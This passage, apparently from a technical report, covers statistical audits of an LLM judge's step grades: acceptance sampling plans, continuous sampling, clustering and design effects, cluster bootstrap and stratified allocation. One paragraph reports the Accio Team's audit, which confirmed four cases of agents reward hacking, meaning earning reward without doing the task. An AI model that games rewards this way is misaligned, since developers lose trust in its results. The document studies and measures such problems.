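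The same calculation gives a larger difference for step grades. Suppose the judge has a false-acceptance share of 0.1%, each batch contains 180,000 accepted steps, and people regrade the whole batch if it fails. The average number of human checks per batch is then about 47,000 with (299, 0) and about 5,300 with (628, 2).

Rectifying inspection also improves the average quality of what leaves the inspector. A batch that fails comes out clean, while a batch that passes still has about its original error rate. Over many batches with error rate *p*, the average outgoing quality is therefore

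AOQ = *p* × *P*(*p*),

apart from a small correction for errors found in the samples. For (299, 0), this is *p*(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹. If the judge is very good, few flawed steps get through because there are few to begin with. If it is poor, almost every batch fails and people clean it. The highest value lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *p* = 299*p*, so *p* = 1/300. At that rate the plan accepts 36.8% of batches, and the average outgoing quality is 36.8% of 1/300, or 0.123%.

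This maximum is the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL). It is about 221 flawed steps per batch of 180,000, averaged over many batches. Since no incoming error rate gives a worse average, the limit also holds when the rate changes between batches. For large batches, Dodge and Romig's tables approximate the AOQL as 0.3679/*n* when *c* is 0 and 1.372/*n* when *c* is 2. The second formula gives (628, 2) an AOQL of 0.22%, so in the worst case this plan lets through more flawed steps on average than (299, 0), although both have the same consumer's risk at a 1% error rate.

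The limit depends on more regrading than most developers could do. At the error rate in the running example, the (299, 0) plan would fail 95% of batches, and people would have to check about 171,000 steps per batch on average. A developer who can have only 600 steps checked would have to withhold a failed batch or pass it to a stronger judge.

Withholding failed batches removes the guarantee, because the released material then includes no cleaned batches to lower the average. If every batch had 1% false acceptances, 5% of batches would pass, and the released material would still be 1% flawed. Regrading failed batches with a stronger judge keeps part of the benefit. If the regraded batches still had 0.3% false acceptances, the AOQL for (299, 0) would rise from 0.12% to about 0.35%. The developer would need to audit the stronger judge to know the 0.3% figure.

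A failed batch also must not be resampled unchanged. A batch with 1% false acceptances has a 5% chance of passing the (299, 0) plan on one attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Taking a second sample

If an auditor extends a sample after seeing an unlucky result, the stated risk no longer holds, but a plan can include a second sample from the start. In Dodge and Romig's double sampling, the auditor accepts the batch if the first sample has at most *c*₁ errors and rejects it if the first sample has more than *c*₂. Otherwise, the auditor takes a second sample and accepts the batch if the two samples together have at most *c*₂ errors.

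For a 1% lot tolerance, a double plan could start with 340 checks and accept the batch if there are no errors. If there is exactly one error, the auditor checks another 188 steps and accepts the batch if those have no errors. The consumer's risk, counting both routes to acceptance, is 5%. At a true error rate of 0.1%, the plan accepts 91% of batches and takes 386 checks on average. The comparable single plan, (473, 1), accepts 92% and always takes 473 checks.

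Dodge and Romig estimate that double sampling usually saves more than 10% and sometimes as much as 50%. They add that interrupting the work to draw a second sample can outweigh this saving. The interruption would matter less for step grades if the auditor drew both samples at the start and used the second only if needed.

Sequential sampling allows a decision after every check, using a test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Klie and colleagues compared sampling plans on text datasets with known annotation errors, running each plan 1,000 times. On one dataset, 6.4% of sentences contained an error, and the plans had to reject most batches with error rates of 3% or more. The single-sampling plan took 585 checks, and the sequential plan took 92 on average. On a second dataset, the error rate of 2% lay between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, where decisions are hardest. The single-sampling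 plan took 682 checks, and the sequential plan took 462 when capped at 682.

Klie and colleagues conclude that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval, but the reduction depends on the settings. Under their looser requirements, the single sampling plan took 305 checks on the second dataset, while a confidence interval took 260 or 501, depending on the error rate assumed in planning. Acceptance sampling also yields less information, because it is designed to sort batches rather than estimate the judge's error rate.

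### Switching rules for a series of batches

A developer who trains continually will audit one batch after another, and past results can determine how strict the next audit should be. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), also called MIL-STD-105E, gives rules for this. It lists data, records and administrative procedures among its uses.

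| Change | Condition in MIL-STD-105E |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | Two rejected batches within five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five accepted batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Ten accepted batches in a row, few errors in their samples, steady production, and a decision that reduced inspection is desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One rejected batch, a borderline result or irregular production |
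| Stop accepting batches by sampling | Five rejected batches in total during tightened inspection |

The rules are needed because the standard indexes its plans by AQL. Such a plan mainly ensures that good batches pass, and on its own it may give weak protection against a bad one. The rules provide that protection over a series of batches, because repeated rejections lead to stricter plans and eventually stop acceptance until the producer corrects the cause. If (628, 2) were the normal plan for step grades, a tightened version could keep the 628 checks but allow only one error, which would cut the chance of accepting a batch with 0.5% false acceptances from 39% to 18%.

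Switching rules work badly when the normal plan often rejects good batches. If a judge's true error rate is 0.1%, well within the 1% tolerance, (299, 0) has a 39% chance of rejecting at least two batches in a given run of five, which would trigger tightened inspection. With (628, 2), the chance is 0.6%.

The US military cancelled MIL-STD-105E in 1995, but civilian standards still use its sampling plans (Vandenbemden, 2026, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*). The current international version, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors check only randomly chosen batches from a producer with a consistently good record. The standard applies to a series of batches from one producer using one process, and each new producer or process needs its own series. For step grades, a new judge model, a new judge prompt or a very different set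 of problems would be good reason to return to normal inspection.

The military moved towards preventing defects at the source. The Department of Defense's *DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (MIL-STD-1916, 1996) encourages contractors to offer effective process controls in place of prescribed sampling. When inspectors sample batches under this standard, one nonconforming item is enough to withhold acceptance and start corrective action.

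### Setting an audit rate for a stream of grades

Some grading has no natural batches, because the judge scores new steps continuously while the solver trains. In 1943, Dodge published a plan for continuous production, later called CSP-1. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes its two phases. The inspector checks every item until *i* items in a row are good, and then checks only a random fraction *f* of items. If a sampled item is bad, the inspector returns to checking every item.

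For accepted steps, *f* is the audit rate during the sampling phase, and the audit rate during the full-checking phase is 100%. If the false-acceptance share is a constant *p*, the long-run average rate is

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ),

and the average share of flawed steps left after checking is *p*(1 − *F*). As with batches, this share rises to a maximum and then falls, because a worse judge triggers more checking. If the developer wants that maximum to be *L*, the two settings have to satisfy

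*f* = (1 − *p*₁)ⁱ⁺¹ / (*iL* + (1 − *p*₁)ⁱ⁺¹), where *p*₁ = (1 + *iL*)/(*i* + 1).

Here *p*₁ is the incoming error rate at which the outgoing share is highest. Several pairs of settings give the same AOQL of 0.5%.

| Clean run required, *i* | Audit rate while sampling, *f* | Average audit rate if 0.1% are flawed | Average audit rate if 1% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.1% | 6.8% | 52% |
| 600 | 0.60% | 1.1% | 71% |
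| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.13% | 92% |

A longer clean run permits a lower audit rate *f* for a good judge, but it means that people must check many more of a poor judge's grades. The lower rate also delays the discovery of a sudden change. Dodge therefore also required that, if the error rate jumps to an unacceptable level *q*, the chance of finding no error in the next *N* items, (1 − *fq*)ᴺ, be small. To have a 95% chance of noticing a jump to 5% false acceptances within 10,000 accepted steps, *f* must be about 0.6%. With an AOQL of 0.5%, this gives the settings in the middle row.

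At the 1% rate in the running example, those settings would average about 129,000 checks per 180,000 accepted steps. Any setting would require heavy checking here, because the developer wants an outgoing rate of at most 0.5% and 1% of the steps the judge accepts are flawed. To remove half of the flawed steps by random checking, people have to check at least half of the steps.

Frequent switching between phases also makes staffing difficult. Dodge and Torrey's CSP-2, from 1951, returns to full checking only if a second error appears within a set number of sampled items after the first. Isolated errors therefore don't trigger full checking, but the plan gives less protection against a sudden decline in grading quality.

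### When the error rate is not stable

The CSP-1 formulas assume statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define as a constant probability of a defect and independence between items. Judges may not meet this condition, since flawed steps can come in clusters and training changes the solver that writes them. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that CSP-1 still guarantees an outgoing limit without statistical control. Hryniewicz gives this limit as (1 − *f*)/(1 + *if*), which is 22% for *i* = 600 and *f* = 0.6%, compared with 0.5% under statistical control.

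The 22% limit assumes an extreme case in which every accepted step is flawed during the sampling phase and sound during full checking. Hryniewicz reports the common criticism that only an "evil demon" trying to outwit the inspector would produce such a pattern. Real judges should do much better, but the gap between 0.5% and 22% shows that the ordinary guarantee depends heavily on a stable error rate.

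Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz designed plans in 1945 that keep errors within the outgoing limit, whatever their pattern. In a version that Girshick describes, applied to the running example, the auditor divides the 180,000 accepted steps into 600 segments of 300 and checks one random step from each, in order. If the number of errors reaches a set value, say 12, people check every step in the remaining segments.

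If a segment contains *d* flawed steps, a random check finds one with probability *d*/300, and on average 299*d*/300 remain. The expected number remaining is therefore 299 times the expected number found. Sampling stops at the twelfth error, so on average at most 299 × 12 = 3,588 flawed steps remain, or 1.99% of the batch. This limit holds for any arrangement of the errors.

With 1% of steps flawed and the flaws spread evenly, the audit has only about a 2% chance of reaching 12 errors, so it would nearly always end after 600 checks. With 3% flawed, the twelfth error would typically turn up around segment 400, leaving some 60,000 steps to regrade. Girshick also warns that the limit applies to the average. Individual stretches of output can be far worse, and certain arrangements of the errors make the quality especially uneven.

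### Assumptions of the classical plans

Lot-by-lot plans avoid some of the difficulties of a continuous stream because the batch is complete before the auditor draws the sample. If the auditor draws single steps at random from a finished list, the probability of acceptance depends only on how many flawed steps the list contains, not on how they cluster. The draws are not independent if the auditor samples whole solutions but counts each step as a separate draw. For this reason, when annotators label several words in each sentence, Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole sentences and counting each as a single item.

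The batch also has to stay fixed. If a developer adds solutions after the audit or regrades some steps with an updated judge, the result no longer covers the whole batch. Dodge and Romig advise against combining items made under different conditions. If a batch mixes easy arithmetic, where the judge rarely errs, with difficult proofs, where it often errs, the batch could pass because its average error rate is acceptable. Smaller and more uniform batches prevent this, but each needs its own sample, nearly as large as the one for the combined batch.

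Dodge and Romig also assume that inspectors never overlook a defect. Human checkers of reasoning steps do overlook flaws, so bad batches are more likely to be accepted than the operating characteristic curve indicates, and full regrading does not leave a batch free of errors.

A more basic objection is that accepting a batch reveals little about any single grade in it. A batch of 180,000 accepted steps that passes (299, 0) may still contain hundreds of flawed ones, and the audit does not identify them. Dodge and Romig acknowledge that a consumer who chooses sampling gives up the chance to make sure that each piece conforms, and that sampling may be unsuitable for characteristics of vital importance.

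They reply that many consumers care about the average. They recommend the AOQL when lots are mixed together in a common storeroom, and a pool of training data is similar. If a solver learns from millions of grades drawn from many batches, the share of false rewards in the whole pool may matter more than whether a particular step was flawed. This argument is weaker if a few flawed steps can do great damage, or if the solver learns to produce a particular kind of flaw that the judge accepts. Almost all the flaws counted in an average of 0.12% could then be of that kind.

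## Sampling steps that belong to the same solution

If an auditor draws 600 accepted steps individually in the running example, they will come from about 590 different solutions. Drawing 60 solutions and having a person check all ten steps in each would be quicker. Both plans produce 600 human verdicts, but the second gives less information because errors tend to cluster within solutions. For example, if the solver misreads the problem in step 2, a judge that overlooks the misreading will probably also accept the later steps that depend on it. A checker who has found the first false acceptance then learns little from the others.

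Solvers' own errors cluster too. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined reasoning that requires a model to track a changing state. The error rate was 3.1% for steps after a correct step and 8.9% for steps after an error.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the grades within a solution are, as the share of the total variance in errors that comes from differences between solutions. It is 0 if errors fall on steps regardless of which solution the steps belong to, and 1 if each solution's grades are either all right or all wrong. If a fraction *p* of all grades is wrong and a checker finds one wrong grade in a solution, each other grade in that solution has a *p* + ρ(1 − *p*) chance of being wrong. With *p* = 1% and ρ = 0.2, this chance is about 21%.

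A short proof in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows how correlation reduces precision. The number of wrong grades in a solution of *m* steps is a sum of *m* variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each variable has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the sum is therefore

*mp*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance compared with the same number of independent checks. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.2, it is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 600 steps in 60 whole solutions therefore give as much information as about 214 independent steps (600/2.8), and the margin of error is 1.67 times (√2.8) as wide as it would be for 600 independent steps.

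Measured correlations between items in the same group differ greatly between datasets. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models gave 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule is close to 0.9 and the design effect is about 40, which widens a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

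None of these figures describes a judge's errors on reasoning steps, so 0.2 is an assumption. A small pilot can't determine it, because at a 1% error rate, 60 solutions would contain only about six wrong grades. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts an upper bound on ρ when an evaluator can't estimate it.

The auditor should also calculate ρ from the judge's errors, not its verdicts. Even an accurate judge's verdicts cluster, because poor solutions contain many flawed steps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a similar problem with repeated judgments of the same item. Two models seemed to have unusually correlated judgments when the analysis pooled correct and incorrect items, but the difference disappeared when it treated the two kinds of items separately.

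### Repeated attempts at one problem

Solutions to the same problem are also related, because a difficulty that causes the judge to misgrade one may cause it to misgrade others. The same formula applies, with *m* as the number of solutions per problem. The effective number of solutions, *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.2, the solutions to one problem provide at most as much information as five independent solutions. The 64 solutions per problem in Wang and colleagues' experiment would be equivalent to 4.7 independent ones.

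In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), for example, the Accio Team, which trains AI agents for office work, audited 4,352 trajectories, each a full record of an agent's actions, for reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward without doing the task. Automatic detectors screened the trajectories, and a second stage reviewed each one in the context of its task. The team confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. It confirmed four cases, all from repeated runs of the same task.

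The four cases make up 0.09% of trajectories. If the trajectories were independent, the exact 95% upper bound would be 0.21%, but the audit found only one exploitable task, and a new set of tasks might contain none or several. Clustering also affects the chance of finding any cases. A random sample of 10% of trajectories would miss all four 66% of the time, while a random sample of 10% of tasks, including every run of each, would miss them 90% of the time. The team attributes the hacking to flaws in its tasks and evaluation systems, and does not think the model was being strategically deceptive.

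Ignoring clustering can also create false differences between systems. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 40 software repositories with 10 tasks each. Treating all 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping the tasks by repository cut this to 3.5%.

If a claim covers only a finished list of grades, and the auditor draws single steps from that list at random, the ordinary formulas hold even when many steps come from the same problem. Anglin confirmed this in simulations where many of the sampled texts had the same author. If the claim extends to new problems, the number of problems in the sample matters, and 30 problems are a small sample even if they contain hundreds of thousands of steps.

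### Precision and reading cost

Sampling single steps gives the most precision per verdict, but a checker usually has to read the earlier steps to judge a later one. If the checker reads from the start, judging a randomly chosen step in a ten-step solution requires reading 5.5 steps on average. The plans below all produce 600 verdicts.

| Plan | Solutions opened | Steps read | Equivalent independent steps if ρ = 0.2 |
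|---|---|---|---|
| 600 single steps | about 590 | about 3,300 | about 600 |
| Three random steps from each of 200 solutions | 200 | about 1,650 | 429 |
| All ten steps from each of 60 solutions | 60 | 600 | 214 |

If reading time is the limit, whole solutions do better. Reading 3,300 steps would cover 330 whole solutions, which are as informative as about 1,180 independent steps. But if checkers can skim the context, single steps can do better. At ρ = 0.2, they do when reading a step for context takes less than 40% of the time needed to grade it. This ignores the time it takes to understand each new problem.

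Skimming the earlier steps is unlikely to work for difficult mathematics. Hard2Verify's annotators took 90 minutes per solution, and at that pace 60 whole solutions would take 90 hours. Drawing 600 single steps and reading everything before each one with the same care would take about 500 hours. A checker who reads the earlier steps that carefully might as well record a verdict on each, although a simple average of those verdicts would give early steps too much weight.

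*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compared drawing single sentences with drawing whole documents, using 946 documents with a score for each sentence. At a cutoff that 80% of scores fall below, drawing single sentences gave 3.1 times the effective sample size of drawing whole documents. The ratio was 2.1 at the 90% cutoff and 1.6 at the 95% cutoff. Clustering therefore reduced precision less for rarer events in this dataset, but a judge's rare errors may not follow the same pattern. The documents also varied greatly in length. The mean was 15 sentences, but the average sentence belonged to a document of 26 sentences. If solutions vary as much, using their mean length in the design-effect formula will understate the loss of precision.

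### Steps after the first error

Checkers can also read each solution from the start and stop at the first flawed step. This saves little reading if most solutions have no flawed steps. If all 19,800 flawed steps in the running example came in runs of six at the end of a solution, stopping early would save about 8% of the reading. It would save far more on Hard2Verify, where more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

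The better reason to stop at the first error is that there is no agreed way to label the steps after it, since valid algebra on a wrong value can count as sound or flawed. The first-error rule that Zheng and colleagues used for ProcessBench leaves those steps unlabelled, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards them.

Hard2Verify's strict rule, which Pandit and colleagues modelled on competition marking, rejects every step that rests on an earlier mistake. Other conventions fall in between:

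- *Beyond the First Error* (2025) marks a later step as incorrect if it builds on the mistake, but as correct if it repairs the mistake or begins a sound new approach.
- *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a step that merely restates an earlier error and rejects one that uses the error to advance the argument.
- *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) gives valid steps with a false premise their own label, "accumulation errors".

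The choice of rule changes the error rate that the audit bounds, even when the judge's verdicts stay the same. Suppose the judge's false acceptances all come from 300 solutions in which step 5 is wrong, steps 6 to 10 depend on it, and the judge accepts every step. Under the strict rule, each solution contains six false acceptances, for a total of 1,800, or 1% of the 180,000 accepted steps. Under the first-error rule, each contains one, and the 1,500 later steps leave the denominator. The false-acceptance share is then 300 of 178,500, or 0.17%, provided no other accepted step follows an error.

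The first-error rule also removes most of the clustering within a solution, because it counts at most one flawed step per solution. However, nobody audits the judge's grades after the first error. This matters most for solvers that often make a mistake, notice it and start again, because much of their useful reasoning may come after that error. The first-error rule is simpler and sufficient if a developer only needs to know where a solution first goes wrong, but if the developer rewards every accepted step, the audit should cover every step under a written rule for inherited errors.

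### From flawed steps to flawed solutions

A developer who trains on whole solutions may care more about how many solutions contain a false acceptance than about the total number of false acceptances. The 1,800 false acceptances in the running example affect 1,800 of the 20,000 solutions, or 9%, if each is in a different solution. If each affected solution contains six, they affect 300 solutions, or 1.5%. The false-acceptance share is 1% in both cases, so they can't be distinguished by auditing single steps.

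A sample of single steps can still give a worst case for the number of affected solutions. With six errors in 600 single steps, the upper bound is about 3,500 false acceptances in the batch. If each were in a different solution, nearly 18% of solutions would be affected. To get a tighter limit, the auditor can draw whole solutions at random and count each one as affected or not. The exact binomial bound then holds without any assumption about ρ, because the solutions are drawn independently even though the steps within them are not.

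A judge may accept one flawed step in a solution but still fail the solution because it rejects another. Pandit and colleagues therefore call grading whole solutions more forgiving than grading steps. A judge can agree with the annotators that a solution is flawed even if it objects to the wrong step.

The audit report should state whether it counts steps or solutions. Kaur shows how easily such units are confused, using the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic language model from 2023. The card reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, from the published count. Reporting "4 errors in 60 solutions" without the number of flawed steps would leave the same gap.

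### Clean samples

Clustering makes a sample more likely to contain no errors. In the running example, a sample of 600 single accepted steps would contain no false acceptances only 0.2% of the time. If the false acceptances come six at a time, a sample of 60 whole solutions would contain none 40% of the time.

If an auditor checks every step in 60 solutions and finds all 600 grades correct, the upper bound on the judge's overall error rate depends on what the auditor assumes about how errors cluster within solutions.

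| Assumption | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All 600 grades are independent | 0.5% |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.2 | 0.9% |
| 214 independent grades | 1.4% |
| No assumption about clustering within solutions | 4.9% |

The last figure is the exact bound on the share of solutions with any wrong grade. Since every solution has ten steps, the share of wrong grades cannot be higher than the share of solutions that contain one. The beta-binomial model draws an error rate for each solution from a beta distribution and treats the grades within that solution as independent, each with that probability of being wrong.

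Kaur objects to putting an effective sample size such as 214 into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials and the design effect describes only the variance. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the nominal count alongside one from a model of the clustering. The nominal interval is too narrow when errors cluster, so it should not serve as the audit's bound. When the sample contains no errors, the effective-size bound of 1.4% is conservative, because it is close to the highest bound that any pattern of errors with a ρ of 0.2 would give.

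### Resampling whole clusters

When a sample contains a fair number of errors, a cluster bootstrap can account for clustering without a value of ρ. The auditor draws 60 solutions with replacement from the 60 in the sample, keeps all the steps of each, and recalculates the error rate. After thousands of repetitions, the 95th percentile of these rates serves as an upper bound. If the sample includes several solutions to each problem and the claim covers new problems, the auditor resamples problems instead. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) resamples problems to avoid intervals that are too narrow. Resampling single steps would break up the clusters and understate the uncertainty, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns.

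The correction for clustering is sometimes small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals in 200 groups of six related pairs. Resampling groups instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11 to 27%, and the most common ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

The cluster bootstrap becomes unreliable with few clusters. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on about 30 texts per person, with each person as a cluster. With fewer than 20 people, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 90% of the time. An ordinary interval that ignored the clusters contained it only about 65% of the time. Intervals based on the effective sample size had close to 95% coverage once Anglin reduced that size to allow for the small number of people. The reduction is about 4% with 60 clusters and 25% with 10. Bowyer and colleagues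 also found that clustered standard errors, a common correction to the Wald interval, gave poor coverage in small samples, while a Bayesian beta-binomial model worked well.

Low error rates cause similar problems even with 60 clusters, because the bootstrap's reliability depends on how many clusters contain an error. Suppose six false acceptances all fall in one of the 60 solutions. More than a third of resamples will leave that solution out, and the bootstrap will put the upper bound on the share of affected solutions at 5%, while the exact bound is 7.7%. If the sample contains no errors, the cluster bootstrap gives a bound of zero, like the ordinary bootstrap. Anglin adds the artificial success and failure as one extra cluster in that case, but the exact bound on whole solutions is safer when judge error rates are near 1%.

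## Stratified audits by verdict and judge confidence

Similarity within groups makes a sample of whole solutions less precise, but it improves precision when the auditor samples from every group. In a stratified audit, the auditor sorts the grades into strata before anyone checks them, draws a random sample from each stratum and weights the results by the strata's sizes. The judge's verdicts already divide the steps into two strata, accepted and rejected, and the judge's confidence can divide these further.

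### Weighting the results

Let *W*ₕ be the share of all grades that belong to stratum *h*, and let *p̂*ₕ be the fraction of wrong grades in the sample from that stratum. The stratified estimate of the overall error rate is

*p̂* = Σ *W*ₕ *p̂*ₕ.

Suppose an auditor in the running example checks 449 accepted and 151 rejected steps, and finds 4 false acceptances and 15 false rejections. The error rates are 0.89% for accepted steps and 9.9% for rejected steps. Accepted steps make up 90% of all grades and rejected steps 10%, so the estimated overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.89% + 0.1 × 9.9%, or 1.8%. Dividing all 19 errors by 600 would give 3.2%, which is too high because rejected steps are 25% of the sample but only 10% of all grades.

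The weighted estimate is correct on average if the auditor draws at random within each stratum and knows the strata's sizes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, point out that this holds for strata based on a model's confidence even when the confidence is miscalibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the model is right. The auditor uses confidence only to sort the grades into strata and estimates the error rates from the human verdicts.

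If *p*ₕ is the true error rate in stratum *h* and the auditor makes *n*ₕ checks there, the variance of the estimate is

Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ,

apart from a finite-population correction in each stratum. The formula contains only the variation within strata. Differences between strata add nothing, because the auditor fixes how many checks each stratum receives instead of leaving it to chance.

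### Dividing 600 checks between accepted and rejected steps

Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of checks. Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of the population, so accepted steps receive 540 of the 600 checks. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the variance. Choi and colleagues derive it with a Lagrange multiplier. To minimise a sum of terms *a*ₕ/*n*ₕ when the total number of checks is fixed, the auditor makes each *n*ₕ proportional to the square root of *a*ₕ. In the variance formula *a*ₕ is *W*ₕ²*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ), which gives

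*n*ₕ ∝ *W*ₕ √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)).

A stratum receives more checks if it is large or if its error rate is closer to 50%. In the running example, 1% of acceptances and 10% of rejections are wrong. Multiplying each stratum's share of steps by the standard deviation of its errors gives 0.9 × 0.0995 = 0.0895 for accepted steps and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for rejected steps. Accepted steps therefore receive 74.9% of the checks, or 449 of 600, and rejected steps receive 151.

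The best division depends on which error rate the auditor wants to estimate. The last three columns below give the standard error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Plan | Accepted steps checked | Rejected steps checked | Overall error rate | False-acceptance share | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 540 | about 60 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 3.7 |
| Proportional | 540 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 3.6 |
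| Equal | 300 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 4.8 |
| Neyman | 449 | 151 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 3.9 |
| Accepted steps only | 600 | 0 | no estimate | 0.41 | no estimate |

For the overall error rate, Neyman allocation has a design effect of 0.77, so its 600 checks give about the same precision as 780 simple random checks. An auditor who cares only about false acceptances should instead draw all 600 checks from accepted steps.

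Stratifying by verdict improves the estimate of the miss rate only slightly. The best plan for estimating that rate would check 581 accepted and 19 rejected steps, and would lower the standard error only to 3.5 points. Nearly all rejected steps are flawed, so a few checks are enough to estimate how many flaws the judge caught. The uncertainty comes from the flawed steps it accepted, which the verdict doesn't separate from the correct ones.

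Neyman allocation depends on the error rates that the audit is meant to estimate, but a rough guess is usually enough. If the auditor divided the checks 500 to 100 instead of 449 to 151, the standard error of the overall rate would rise only from 0.49 to 0.50 percentage points.

### Strata based on the judge's confidence

To find false acceptances more easily, the auditor needs some sign of which acceptances are doubtful. This could be a process reward model's score, a probability stated by a prompted judge, or the level of agreement among repeated reviews. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that process reward models usually output a single score with no indication of how far to trust it. Their model, BetaPRM, also estimates how certain the score is, so an auditor could put two steps with the same score into different strata. Like the Math-Shepherd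 labels, both numbers concern the chance of reaching the right final answer, but they might still separate reliable grades from unreliable ones, and the human checks would show whether they do.

Suppose the judge in the running example accepted 150,000 steps with high confidence, of which 300 (0.2%) are flawed, and 30,000 with low confidence, of which 1,500 (5%) are flawed. The total is still 1,800 false acceptances in 180,000 steps. Neyman allocation would divide 600 checks almost equally, with 304 for the high-confidence acceptances and 296 for the low-confidence ones. The standard error of the false-acceptance share would be 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for 600 simple random checks. Simple random sampling would need about 1,100 checks to match that precision.

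Proportional allocation, with 500 and 100 checks, would lower the standard error only to 0.40. It removes the part of a simple random sample's variance that is due to differences between strata, Σ *W*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)²/*n*, where *p* is the overall rate. When errors are rare, this part is small even if the strata differ greatly. Here one stratum has 25 times the error rate of the other, yet the difference accounts for only 3% of the variance.

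Unequal allocation improves precision only if the confidence scores help predict where the judge errs. If both strata actually had an error rate of 1%, splitting the sample into 304 and 296 checks would give a standard error of 0.49 percentage points, worse than the 0.41 of a simple random sample. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the auditor would have moved checks away from five-sixths of the population for no benefit.

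### What simulated audits found

Choi and colleagues tested confidence strata on multiple-choice benchmarks, using the known answers in place of human verdicts. Each model gave an answer and stated its confidence from 1 to 100. The team divided this range into up to five strata, merging any that were too small, and simulated 5,000 audits for each plan. The stated confidence was often far too high. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59.6 points.

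Stratifying nevertheless reduced error modestly when labels were allocated in proportion to stratum size, but equal allocation was much worse than not stratifying. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, correctly. With 200 labels, the root-mean-square error in estimating this accuracy was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under a Neyman allocation calculated from the true error rates. A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points.

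Equal allocation did badly because most answers fell into a few high-confidence strata, which received too few labels for their weight. It does not hurt the estimate of the overall error rate in the running example, because the smaller stratum there has a much higher error rate and needs extra checks.

Stratifying by predicted errors has a longer record in computer vision. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by a model's predicted performance. Their estimates of the model's accuracy were consistently more precise than those from simple random sampling, with efficiency gains of up to tenfold. Such gains require predictions that separate right answers from wrong ones well, and error rates high enough for the separation to matter.

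Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared several ways to use an automatic judge's scores when human labels are limited. They simulated audits on three datasets of human preferences and on AttributedQA, where people had judged whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 systems. In the main experiments, the auditor could see a quarter of the human labels.

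Sorting the items into ten score bins and sampling each bin in proportion to its size reduced the error. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference datasets and at least twice as high for ten or more of the 19 systems on AttributedQA. The advantage disappeared when the team shuffled the scores among the items, so it came from the information in the scores and not from the binning itself.

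Moving labels towards items the judge seemed uncertain about lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for a system called Post + rerank. The judge gave that system's top bin scores of nearly 1, although people found only 77% of those answers supported. Because of these scores, the allocation rule cut the bin's sample from 25 labels to 5, even though the human verdicts there varied a great deal. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 test settings, and making them more moderate lowered it in 20.

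A judge that accepts flawed steps with high confidence would create the same problem in an audit of step grades. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and taking a weighted average of the human labels. They suggest five to ten strata, or fewer when labels are scarce. In one dataset with 100 labels, dividing each of four task groups into ten bins produced 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels.

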